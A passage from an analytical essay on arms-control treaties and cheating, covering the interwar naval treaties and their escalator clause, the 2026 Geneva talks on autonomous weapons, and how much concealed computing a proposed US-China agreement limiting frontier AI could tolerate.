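None of these treaties provided for inspections, and spies and newspapers could count battleships but not determine their tonnage. Coe and Vaynman found that the British Admiralty knew it would miss small excesses in tonnage but thought them marginal, because it expected to notice large ones.

Several governments built ships heavier than they had agreed to or declared. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than 1,000 tons, and Japan declared its *Mogami* class at 8,500 tons but built the ships considerably heavier. Germany, which had accepted the size limits through agreements with Britain, declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons and built it at nearly 42,000. The historian Matthew Wright, writing for Navy General Board in 2018, argues that only Britain, France and the United States felt they had to meet the limits.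 Accusing another government of cheating meant accusing it of breaking international law, and nobody had evidence solid enough to do that.

The extra weight gave individual ships thicker armour or more powerful engines, but it did not add cruisers to Japan's fleet, and the limits on numbers mattered more to the balance between fleets. Most of these violations were too small to be militarily significant by the standard that American officials later applied to missile treaties, though the *Bismarck* comes close to meeting it.

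### Japan gives notice

Any of the five parties could end the Washington Treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, but not before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending it in 1936. Its ambassador, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to abolish the ratios. The US secretary of state, Cordell Hull, regretted the decision in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934) but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

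The five powers met again in London in December 1935. Japan proposed a "common upper limit", the same maximum for every navy, and walked out within weeks when the others refused. Davis (1936), who had led the American delegation, explained the American reasoning to senators in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*. He argued that the United States and Britain had more to defend, so a Japanese fleet as large as theirs would be superior in practice. He also thought the old treaties had failed because they were too rigid, and hoped a more flexible one would last longer.

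### The escalator clause

Britain, France and the United States signed the new treaty on 25 March 1936. It no longer limited how many ships a navy could have. It did limit the size of each type, and it required each party to tell the others what it planned to build at least four months before work began. Japan and Italy had not signed, so the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936) dealt with outsiders in two ways:

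- **Guns.** The maximum calibre for capital ships fell from 16 inches to 14. If any of the five Washington powers had not accepted this by 1 April 1937, the limit would go back to 16 inches automatically.
- **Size.** The maximum for a capital ship stayed at 35,000 tons. If an outsider authorised, built or bought a bigger one, any party could announce that it needed to exceed the limit, and by how much. The parties then had three months to agree on the smallest possible increase. If they failed, each was free to build what it liked.

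The 1930 treaty already had a simpler escalator clause, aimed mainly at France and Italy. If an outsider's new ships endangered one of the three largest navies, that navy could exceed its limits and the other two could grow in proportion. In 1936, Britain wanted to keep more destroyers than its quota allowed and proposed a friendly arrangement. US Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied that it would be preferable for Britain to invoke the clause, and reserved the American right to keep a proportionate number of extra destroyers.

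The gun limit was the first to rise, and the result showed that an automatic clause does not protect a state that has to commit itself before the trigger date. Early in 1937 Britain prepared to tell Japan that every other major naval power, including Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union, had agreed to 14 inches, according to a U.S. State Department telegram. Japan still refused, and on 1 April the limit returned to 16 inches. The United States could still put 16-inch guns on the two battleships it was about to build. But Britain had needed to order the guns for its 1937 ships by late 1936, before Japan gave a final answer, so all five ships of its new *King George V* class had 14-inch guns.

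Raising the size limit took longer. By the end of 1937 British and American officials believed that Japan was planning battleships of at least 43,000 tons. On 5 February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan to assure them that it would stay within the limits, and said they would otherwise reclaim the freedom to exceed them. Japan refused on 12 February, according to Hansard (1938), the record of Britain's parliament. The newspaper reports *Details Refused* and *Navy Strength* recorded Japan's arguments that its silence did not prove it was building oversized ships and that a weaker navy needed secrecy. Japan's refusal was another case of the trade-off between transparency and security.

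The clause required an actual ship, but the three governments had only suspicions. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), Hull admitted on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one, but argued that Japan's refusal to provide information was itself a threat to American security. Johnson reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that France could not confirm the rumours either, and feared what a first departure from the limits would do to its position. The three governments invoked the clause anyway at the end of March.

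They then spent three months negotiating how far to raise the limit. Britain wanted about 40,000 tons, partly because its naval dockyards could not take much wider ships. On 3 May, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull gave 45,000 tons as the lowest limit the United States would accept. When Britain objected, Hull offered a choice between 45,000 tons and no limit. Britain gave way because it worried that no limit would encourage Germany and other continental powers to build more. On 30 June the three signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and kept the gun limit at 16 inches. Britain added that it would not exceed 40,000 tons for the present, and Germany accepted the new limit the same day, as Hansard records. Italy, which had stayed out in 1936, joined on 2 December, according to the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March,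 1936* (1938).

Japan had begun building the *Yamato* in November 1937, three months before it refused to give assurances. The ship was to weigh more than 60,000 tons and carry 18-inch guns. The American naval attachés in Tokyo had passed on a guess of 50,000 tons early that year, which was too low but closer than the later estimate. So the new limit was set to match a ship much smaller than the real one. The *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, and the first American 45,000-ton battleship followed in 1943.

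The escalator clause protected the parties better than it influenced Japan. It let them respond to an outsider while keeping a common limit among themselves, which even drew Italy in. But Japan had little to gain from a limit on ship size, because it could not match the United States in numbers and was counting on better individual ships. In the earlier model, an escalator clause raises S, the payoff to a state whose rival arms. It lowers T, the rival's gain from arming, only if the other states find out early and build quickly.

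The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty might have benefited from a similar clause. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, writes in a 2021 brief for CSBA, an American defence think tank, that Russia's defence minister told his American counterpart in 2007 that Russia wanted missiles in the south and east to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year the two governments invited other countries to accept the treaty's ban, and none did. Edelman thinks Russia decided soon afterwards to develop missiles that the treaty prohibited. A clause allowing it to build a limited number in response to countries outside the treaty would have given it a legal alternative. But the missiles were mobile, and NATO would have feared that Russia would move them west.

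### Were the democracies weaker in 1941?

Walsh blamed the treaties for the state of the American navy. He said the country was "lulled into sleep" by the idea that it should set an example, and almost stopped building even the ships it was allowed. Congress did not authorise a fleet up to the full treaty limits until 1934. The 1922 treaty also froze fortifications on many Pacific islands, which ended a 1919 plan to make Guam a strong naval base. Japan captured Guam within days of attacking Pearl Harbor. The political scientist Robert Kaufman similarly argued in a 1990 book that the treaties restrained the democracies more than Japan.

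This is the best historical case for Ford's fear that honest governments disarm themselves. But Walsh's own evidence shows that American reluctance outlasted the treaties. In 1938, more than a year after they had expired, 28 senators and 100 representatives voted against the first expansion beyond the old limits. In February 1939 the House rejected $5 million for harbour works on Guam by 205 votes to 168. Since Congress refused to pay even for these works, it probably would not have paid for a fortress in the 1920s, even without the treaties.

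Other scholars judge the treaties more favorably. Coe and Vaynman credit them with holding down spending on large warships for more than a decade, although the powers kept arming in other ways. Emily Goldman, in a 1994 study, credited the Washington settlement with easing political disputes in the Pacific as well as the naval race. John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), points out that the ratio was itself an advantage Britain and the United States had won over Japan.

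Japan's conduct is the strongest evidence for this view. Its admirals resented the ratio, and before 1922 they had planned a fleet of 16 modern capital ships. Yet Japan started no battleships between 1922 and 1937. It might not have been able to afford the whole plan, so the treaties may not account for every ship it didn't build, but it could surely have afforded some.

The long holiday in battleship building left Britain with too few factories for heavy guns, which Wright describes as a bottleneck when it rearmed. Battleships also mattered less than expected. Japanese aircraft sank the *Prince of Wales*, which had 14-inch guns, in December 1941, and bigger guns would not have saved it. On balance, the treaties delayed the battleship race by about 14 years and saved money, some of which went into cruisers. The American weakness of 1941 was due more to ships that Congress chose not to build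 than to ships the treaties forbade.

### Entry into force, notice and review

A treaty takes effect only when enough states have ratified it, and negotiators decide in advance which states those must be. All five signatories had to ratify the 1922 treaty, but the 1930 treaty required only the United States, Japan and the members of the British Commonwealth, so France and Italy could not delay it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states, and it took effect in 1970 without France or China.

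The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors, ratify it, so each of them has a veto. When Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, the number of missing states rose to nine, including the United States and China. This strict threshold means that the treaty never binds a state to stop testing while a named rival remains free to test. But it also lets holdouts block the treaty without penalty and demand something in return for ratifying. Each can also blame another for its refusal, as Pakistan blames India. Even without the treaty in force, only India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons in the 25 years after it opened for signature. But no state can demand an inspection of a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect. A low threshold combined with an escalator clause would remove the holdouts' veto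 and still let members respond to them.

The longer the notice a treaty requires, the smaller the head start a departing state can get. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months, and the 1922 treaty required two years, a large part of the time needed to build a battleship. Japan spent the two years designing the *Yamato*, but its rivals could also prepare. Japan's notice ended the treaty for everyone, so Japan could not escape the limits while its rivals remained bound by them. However, a government in a hurry may cheat rather than wait out a long notice period. The naval treaties also let a party at war suspend its obligations, which the mine treaty does not allow.

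Review dates give an unhappy member a reason to wait instead of leaving, and a holdout an occasion to negotiate its way in, but they also give both a chance to make threats. Japan used the conference planned for 1935 to demand equality, and its threat to leave was credible because the treaties were about to expire. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had a similar opportunity in 1995, when they had to decide how long to extend it. They made it permanent, and in doing so the members without nuclear weapons gave up their best chance to press the five nuclear powers to disarm.

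## Autonomous weapons: a treaty without the United States and Russia?

Any of the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can stop negotiations from beginning. This veto comes much earlier than the one in the nuclear test-ban treaty, which any of 44 named states can keep from taking effect. CCW members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. Nearly 100 of them wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, but the conference ended without a mandate to do so.

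### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the CCW committee on autonomous weapons, proposed 30 days over two years. On 29 October, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to start negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

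A majority vote in Geneva would almost certainly have started the negotiations, but the consensus rule forced the majority to keep weakening its text until Russia and the United States would both accept it. The stages below come from Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| When | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
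| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or else "consider and formulate", a protocol or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

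By 2:00 on Saturday the text no longer included a promise of a treaty, but Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorised it to agree to any negotiations.

According to Jurist, a group of experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting the instrument before states decide whether to make it binding. Both the draft and the decision need consensus, so Russia and the United States each have two more chances to use a veto. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). It is a step forward in that the experts' previous mandate was only to collect possible "elements" of an instrument. But Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes to those elements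 in September and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The same delegations can make late changes to the draft in 2028.

### What the main military powers said

The United States wanted five more years of expert work towards a non-binding text. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) summarises the American working paper of 4 November. In that paper, the United States argued that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, and that autonomous functions can make attacks less dangerous to civilians. It also objected that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it. The speed argument is reasonable, but governments can also drop non-binding rules quickly, as American policy on land mines shows.

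Russia told a preparatory meeting in September, which the UN transcribed as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions. It thought autonomous weapons had big advantages and wanted each state to decide for itself how humans should control them. In November it held up the agenda on the first day of the conference. It had long objected to letting observers such as the European Union speak freely.

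China was more accommodating. At the September meeting it asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept, and it was not one of the five states that voted against the October resolution. In 2024 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that weapons using AI should remain under human control. But in 2018 China proposed defining a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, among other things, nobody could stop once it had started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could join a ban on it without changing its plans.

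Ukraine did not vote against the October resolution either, though it has more use for autonomous weapons than almost any other country. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous drones were a logical and inevitable next step, and that the country was doing a lot of research on them.

### Refusing is different from cheating

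A government that planned to sign a treaty and cheat would have had good reason to let the negotiations go ahead, because a treaty without inspections would barely constrain it and might restrain its rivals. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and violated it. Russia instead held out until 3:30 a.m. to keep one verb out of a non-binding text. This suggests that Russia expects a treaty to hurt it, perhaps because its enemies would recover its drones and publish the evidence. Russia may also have had other motives, such as not wanting a majority of states to set its military policy, and it could still join a treaty later and cheat.

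Ford worried that the United States would obey a ban that Russia and China ignored, but that cannot happen while the United States refuses to join. Allies that joined could still end up in that position, and a French or German brigade might have to fight beside Americans using weapons that its own government had renounced. This is the practical problem behind the American complaint about separate legal regimes. The cluster munitions convention dealt with it by letting members fight alongside states that use the weapon.

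### Why some bans hold

Scharre and Lamberth looked at attempts to restrict weapons since ancient times, many of which failed, and asked why some worked. They concluded that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably not feasible, but that states could restrict particular uses. Two of their six criteria, the weapon's military value and how horrible people think it is, affect whether states want a restriction. The other four affect whether a restriction can work: how clear the rule is, whether armies can comply with it, whether states can verify that others comply, and how many states have to take part.

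Their example of a narrow ban that has held is the CCW's own protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995. It forbids laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, damage sensors or dazzle people temporarily, and the protocol does not cover accidental blinding. At the time, a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyes, and the Pentagon was developing a rifle-mounted one, which it cancelled that autumn. China, Russia and the United States all eventually joined, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers on any scale.

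The protocol has no inspections, and whether it bans a laser depends on the laser's purpose, since a powerful range-finder can also injure eyes. The treaty worked despite both features, which are common objections to a treaty on autonomous weapons. But it was probably an easy case, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot the enemy instead, so armies gave up very little. In terms of the earlier model, the temptation to cheat was low enough that each side preferred to hold back if the others did.

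Applied to autonomous weapons, the six criteria give less encouraging results, and they differ by type of weapon.

| | Blinding lasers | Small autonomous weapons that attack people | Autonomous weapons in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low | High for an army short of soldiers | High |
| Perceived horribleness | High | High | Disputed |
| Clarity of a rule | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Ability to comply | Easy | Harder when jamming cuts off the pilot | Harder when jamming cuts off the operator |
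| Ability to verify | Poor | Poor, unless the rule covers size | Poor |
| States needed | A few with advanced laser programmes | Dozens of drone makers | Dozens |

States have yet to fully agree on a definition of autonomous weapons, as Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at SIPRI, points out in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. An air-defence gun that shoots down incoming missiles and a drone that hunts soldiers can both select and attack targets by themselves, but few people find the gun horrible. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has therefore called for bans on weapons that target people and on those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, rather than on all autonomous weapons.

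### What armies already use

Israel has sold a weapon that chooses its own targets since the 1990s. The weapon, a drone called the Harpy, circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. The newer worry is about weapons that pick out people and vehicles, which are much harder than radars to identify as military or civilian.

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality". Blanchard writes that their use in Ukraine causes casualties every day, but does not document a particular attack. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that armies have used semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but attributes the claim that fully autonomous weapons have seen early use to media reports cited by a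 campaigner. A UN panel wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had hunted down retreating fighters with drones that could attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones were in autonomous mode at the time, or that they killed anyone.

Most of the well-documented cases in Ukraine involve terminal guidance, an intermediate step between remote control and full autonomy. The pilot marks a target on a screen while the radio link still works, and software steers the drone the rest of the way. This helps because jamming often cuts the link to a small drone in the last few hundred metres of its flight. Kateryna Bondar, writing for CSIS in 2025, estimated that such technology raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% cuts the number of drones an army needs for each hit from nearly seven to fewer than one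 and a half.

Under the usual definition this is not an autonomous weapon, because a human has chosen the target. A treaty could therefore leave armies with much of the benefit of AI in drones. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable also resist jamming and keep a pilot in control, though the cable limits their range. Letting the drone choose the target as well mainly allows an army to use fewer pilots and attack where no pilot can see. That helps Ukraine, which is short of soldiers, but less than the general enthusiasm for military AI suggests.

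In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets on its own. The drone contained a Chinese-made computer built around a module from the American company Nvidia. Recovered parts can show what a drone is able to do, but not whether a person approved a given attack.

### Would the old mechanisms work?

Fear of retaliation in kind is likely to deter the use of autonomous weapons less than it deterred the use of poison gas. A soldier under attack from a drone cannot tell whether a pilot is steering it. If both armies adopt autonomous drones, the effects may not cancel out, since the side with fewer soldiers gains more from replacing pilots. Russia and Ukraine can already retaliate against each other with similar drones, but both have continued to add autonomy.

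The threat of retaliation might still protect a rule against a visible act, such as releasing thousands of small drones over a city to kill whomever they find. A government would know about the attack at once and could respond in kind. But mistakes would be a problem, as they were with the *Athenia* in 1939. If software misidentified a bus as a troop carrier, the country attacked would have to decide whether the strike was a fault or a new policy.

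Detection has become harder since Scharre said that no country could hide the production of millions of lethal mini-drones. He assumed that a factory making millions of armed drones would look suspicious. Ukraine alone made more than two million drones in 2024, by its government's count, and made them openly, since almost all needed a pilot. An army that owns a million piloted drones with suitable cameras and processors could turn them into autonomous weapons with a software update. The breakout time would be very short, and inspectors could do little once the update started.

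Scharre and Lamberth suggest four ways around the problem: intrusive inspections, limits on a weapon's physical features, rules about observable behaviour, and limits on computing hardware. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed another, in which armies would keep sealed records of every attack to prove later that a human had authorised it. This could work between governments that want to prove their innocence. A government at war would hesitate to open records that show how it finds its targets, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman described. It could also withhold the records of an illegal attack and blame lost equipment.

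Slowing the supply of parts looks difficult too. Nuclear inspectors can track enriched uranium because few plants make it and almost nobody outside the nuclear industry needs it. A small drone needs motors, a battery, a camera and a processor, which all have large civilian markets. The Nvidia module in the V2U reached Russia despite export controls. But controls can be useful without stopping every shipment, because it is much easier to smuggle a few hundred processors than half a million. Russell's idea of making sellers check large orders would affect exactly the armies that want the most drones. China would have to cooperate, because it makes most of the world's small drones and their parts.

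Stigma has the weakest basis here. Campaigners against land mines could show photographs of children injured by mines years after a war, and everybody knew which weapon was responsible. An autonomous drone causes the same injuries as a piloted one. The United States also argues that autonomy can spare civilians, which could turn out to be true for some weapons, such as a missile that recognises a school bus and turns away. Public opinion could still help campaigners. In a 2026 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which favours a treaty, 94% of British respondents supported one. The earlier record suggests that such feeling restrains governments until they need the weapon badly.

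### Three routes

The political scientist Robert Trager and Laura Luca argued in *Foreign Policy* in 2022 for a non-proliferation approach to autonomous weapons. A bargain modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would require little of the leading military powers at first, so the United States and Russia would have less reason to refuse it than to refuse a ban. The leading powers also share an interest in keeping autonomous weapons away from terrorists and rebels. The NPT itself began with this kind of shared interest between Washington and Moscow.

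But too many countries have already started. Turkey made the drones that the UN panel described in Libya, and Israel, Iran and Ukraine all have drone industries. Inspectors would also have no equivalent of enriched uranium to count. Non-proliferation seems better suited to the most advanced systems, such as software that coordinates large swarms, than to a single drone that recognises a tank. It would also offend many of the 163 states that voted for negotiations, since it would let the countries that blocked a treaty keep their weapons. The NPT at least promised states without nuclear weapons something in return.

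Russell would prioritise banning small anti-personnel weapons, because a few people could release them in enormous numbers. A treaty could forbid autonomous weapons below a certain weight or explosive charge and still allow autonomous tanks, ships and missile defences. Inspectors can weigh a drone without examining its software. Larger weapons also cost more and take up more space, so it would be harder for an attacker to send a million of them.

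The difficulty is again the piloted drone of the same size. If the treaty allows it, an army can keep a huge legal stock and add the forbidden software later. If the treaty bans small armed drones, Ukraine would have to give up one of its most important weapons, which no Ukrainian government would do during this war. As a compromise, negotiators could allow only small armed drones whose processors are too weak to recognise people. That would also rule out most terminal guidance, and processors keep getting smaller and cheaper. The case for this approach was stronger in 2017, when few armies depended on small drones. It may become stronger again when the war ends, if armies can replace some small drones with larger weapons.

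**A treaty among willing states.** Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will now have to look outside the CCW. They could hold their own conference, as Norway did for cluster munitions, or use the General Assembly, which decides by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade, and within a week the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. The votes of October 2026 do not guarantee a similar result, because the resolution asked the CCW to negotiate, and some governments that supported it may not want a treaty without the United States.

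Critics object that such a treaty would bind only states that threaten nobody. Austria, New Zealand and Panama, three of the seven countries that proposed negotiations, are unlikely to attack anyone with autonomous drones, while Russia, Israel and the United States would carry on as before. The critics are probably right about the first few years. The treaty would also not protect Ukrainians, just as the mine ban has not protected them from Russian mines. But members that neither want the weapons nor face them would lose little by giving them up. The objection is therefore a much better argument that the treaty would be useless than that it would be harmful.

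Supporters can answer that militarily powerful states can also join. Britain, for example, joined the ban on cluster munitions after first resisting it. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* lists 42 states, including 14 NATO members, that considered the draft elements ready for formal negotiations. If France and Germany joined a binding treaty, their arms companies would have to stop making and selling whatever it banned, and manufacturers elsewhere would lose two large customers. States that have not yet bought autonomous weapons would find fewer sellers and have to explain why they wanted them.

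France and Germany seem unlikely to join. The Straits Times reported that before the conference, they and Britain proposed talks that left open whether the result would be binding. Russia and the United States eventually accepted something similar. Countries near Russia are even less likely to join, since Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have just left the mine ban to keep their options open. If no large arms producer joined, members would be like Schelling's whalers, who gain nothing by limiting their catch while enough other ships hunt freely.

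Negotiators could make joining less risky by borrowing the escalator clause from the naval treaty of 1936. A member could suspend the limits if an outsider attacked it with the forbidden weapons, while the other members stayed bound. Poland might find such a treaty easier to accept than the mine ban. But a member would have to keep designs and trained crews ready, and a drone's software would make that easy, even in secret. The limits would also stop applying in the wars where civilians were most likely to encounter the weapons.

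## Limits on frontier AI: how much cheating a US-China agreement could survive

Dozens of countries can build armed drones, but most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two could cover most of it. Frontier AI also has supply bottlenecks that drones lack. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and that only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines needed to make them. The largest computing sites are also easy to see from space.

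But the temptation to cheat is much greater. Frontier AI might give its only owner a lead that no later punishment could undo, and in the earlier model, even certain detection fails to deter cheating when the prize is large enough. Software is also easy to copy, and a stolen AI model works as soon as it runs on suitable chips, whereas a state that steals a missile's blueprints still has to build the missile. And progress is so fast that a cheating state could train a new model and use it to help develop the next one before its rivals had agreed on what the evidence showed.

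How much a government gains by cheating depends on whether it can control the AI it builds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction, including in the country that built it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being the only owner of a superintelligence is worth 100 to a government that keeps control of it and −1,000 to one that loses control. Mutual restraint is worth 3, as before. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the government puts the risk of losing control below about 9%. If both governments put the risk above that, neither wants to build the system, and each mainly needs to know that the other sees the danger too. But if one government puts the risk at 20% and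 the other at 2%, the second will still want to cheat.

### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, start as the only members of its executive council, and try to bring in every other state.

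The draft bans training runs that take more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so companies could no longer train models as large as some they had already released. People could keep using existing models.

To check this, governments have to know where the chips are. The draft counts them in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip, and nobody could keep more than 16 together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the monitored sites. The United States and China would each check the other without having to rely on a neutral agency. This arrangement worsens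 the trade-off between transparency and security, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks.

States that stay outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and on the machines that make them. If one of them still worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then act to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Such threats could succeed against a small country that has to import its chips, but they would be far more dangerous against a nuclear power such as Russia. If the United States or China broke the agreement, nobody would be strong enough to force it to comply, and the other could only resume its own work or threaten to.

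Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about everyone else, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. In Schelling's terms, the smallest group that gains from restraint is two states, but only for a while. The draft agreement requires the United States to give up its lead, and its designers admit that no government is ready to sign it. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, then adding restrictions in stages.

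### What 10,000 hidden chips could do

Suppose one party hides 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the smallest site that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect. Each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second. If the project uses 40% of that capacity, its chips together perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second, and reach 10^26 in about 290 days. The same sum for other sizes gives these times:

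| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Strong models can be trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24, which these chips could perform in about 12 days, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues class both as near-frontier models of 2025. A cheat could finish a run of 10^26 operations, at least 20 times as many as either model took, in under ten months at a site on the edge of what satellites can detect.

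The low detection rates that were enough in the repeated game are too low here. An 11% yearly chance of exposure would probably expose a programme that has to stay secret for a decade, but it gives only about a 9% chance of catching a project that finishes in 290 days. To have a 90% chance of catching that project in time, the other side would need a more than 20% chance of detecting it each month. It would then still have to respond before the project finished.

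The figure of 10,000 chips is shaky because it comes from one open-source study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in the sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, which is about what 10,000 of these chips need, and missed the four that drew less. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a single study cannot show how small a site agencies could find if they tried harder. Intelligence services have better images, as well as informants and intercepted messages.

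However, nobody was trying to hide Clymer's sites. If a government is concealing its work, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Below about 10,000 chips, sites increasingly resemble ordinary commercial buildings, and there are far more of those to check.

The search would be hardest at the start. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which might leave about a million unaccounted for. If the agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would in principle need to search for hidden stocks only once. But 10,000 chips is less than 1% of the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China, so the first count would have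 to be very accurate.

The comparison with no agreement is more encouraging. Ten thousand chips are about one in 2,000 of the world's total, so a state that cheated with that many would have a far smaller programme than it would run in an open race. The same was true of the state with hidden drones in the earlier example. But while a few hundred drones can't design better drones, a small AI project might find better methods and use them to catch up with much larger projects, or to pull ahead of rivals that had stopped. Experts disagree about how much a shortage of chips would slow such a project. The more it would, the more cheating an agreement could survive.

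### Why a fixed cap wears out

Better algorithms and data let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 a little over four years from now, and anyone could then train it without breaking the cap. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that the number falls about sixfold a year, which would shorten this to about two and a half years.

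Hidden projects would also need fewer chips. At a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a job that takes 10,000 chips now would take 1,000 in about two years, well below the size at which Clymer's program stopped finding sites. At a sixfold yearly gain, the same drop would take about 15 months.

Governments could respond by lowering the cap every year, but they would then have to find smaller and smaller sites. A higher cap would be easier to check but would allow larger training runs. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set caps from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Ten thousand hidden chips would need almost eight years to reach the highest cap, but that cap would also allow a training run 250 times as large as DeepSeek-R1's.

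### Checking research as well as chips

A cap on computing becomes less effective over time, so the draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban, but acknowledges that checking would be hard. An earlier study of two leading models found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the new methods in them. Eight is half the number the draft would let anyone keep unmonitored, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

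People are easier to watch than chips on this scale. Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Governments could interview them, reward whistleblowers and station auditors inside companies, just as American regulators have kept inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report only violations to the inspectors, which would protect trade secrets if both sides trusted the system. Anyone who cheated would also eventually need more chips to test ideas, because many that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

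Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the cap could last for decades. But one discovery could shorten that considerably. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold by itself.

Whistleblowers will also matter less as AI takes over more of the research. It took a defector to reveal the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. A secret AI project might need only a few dozen people to supervise thousands of copies of a model, and the copies would be unlikely to reveal the project.

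### When and how to leave

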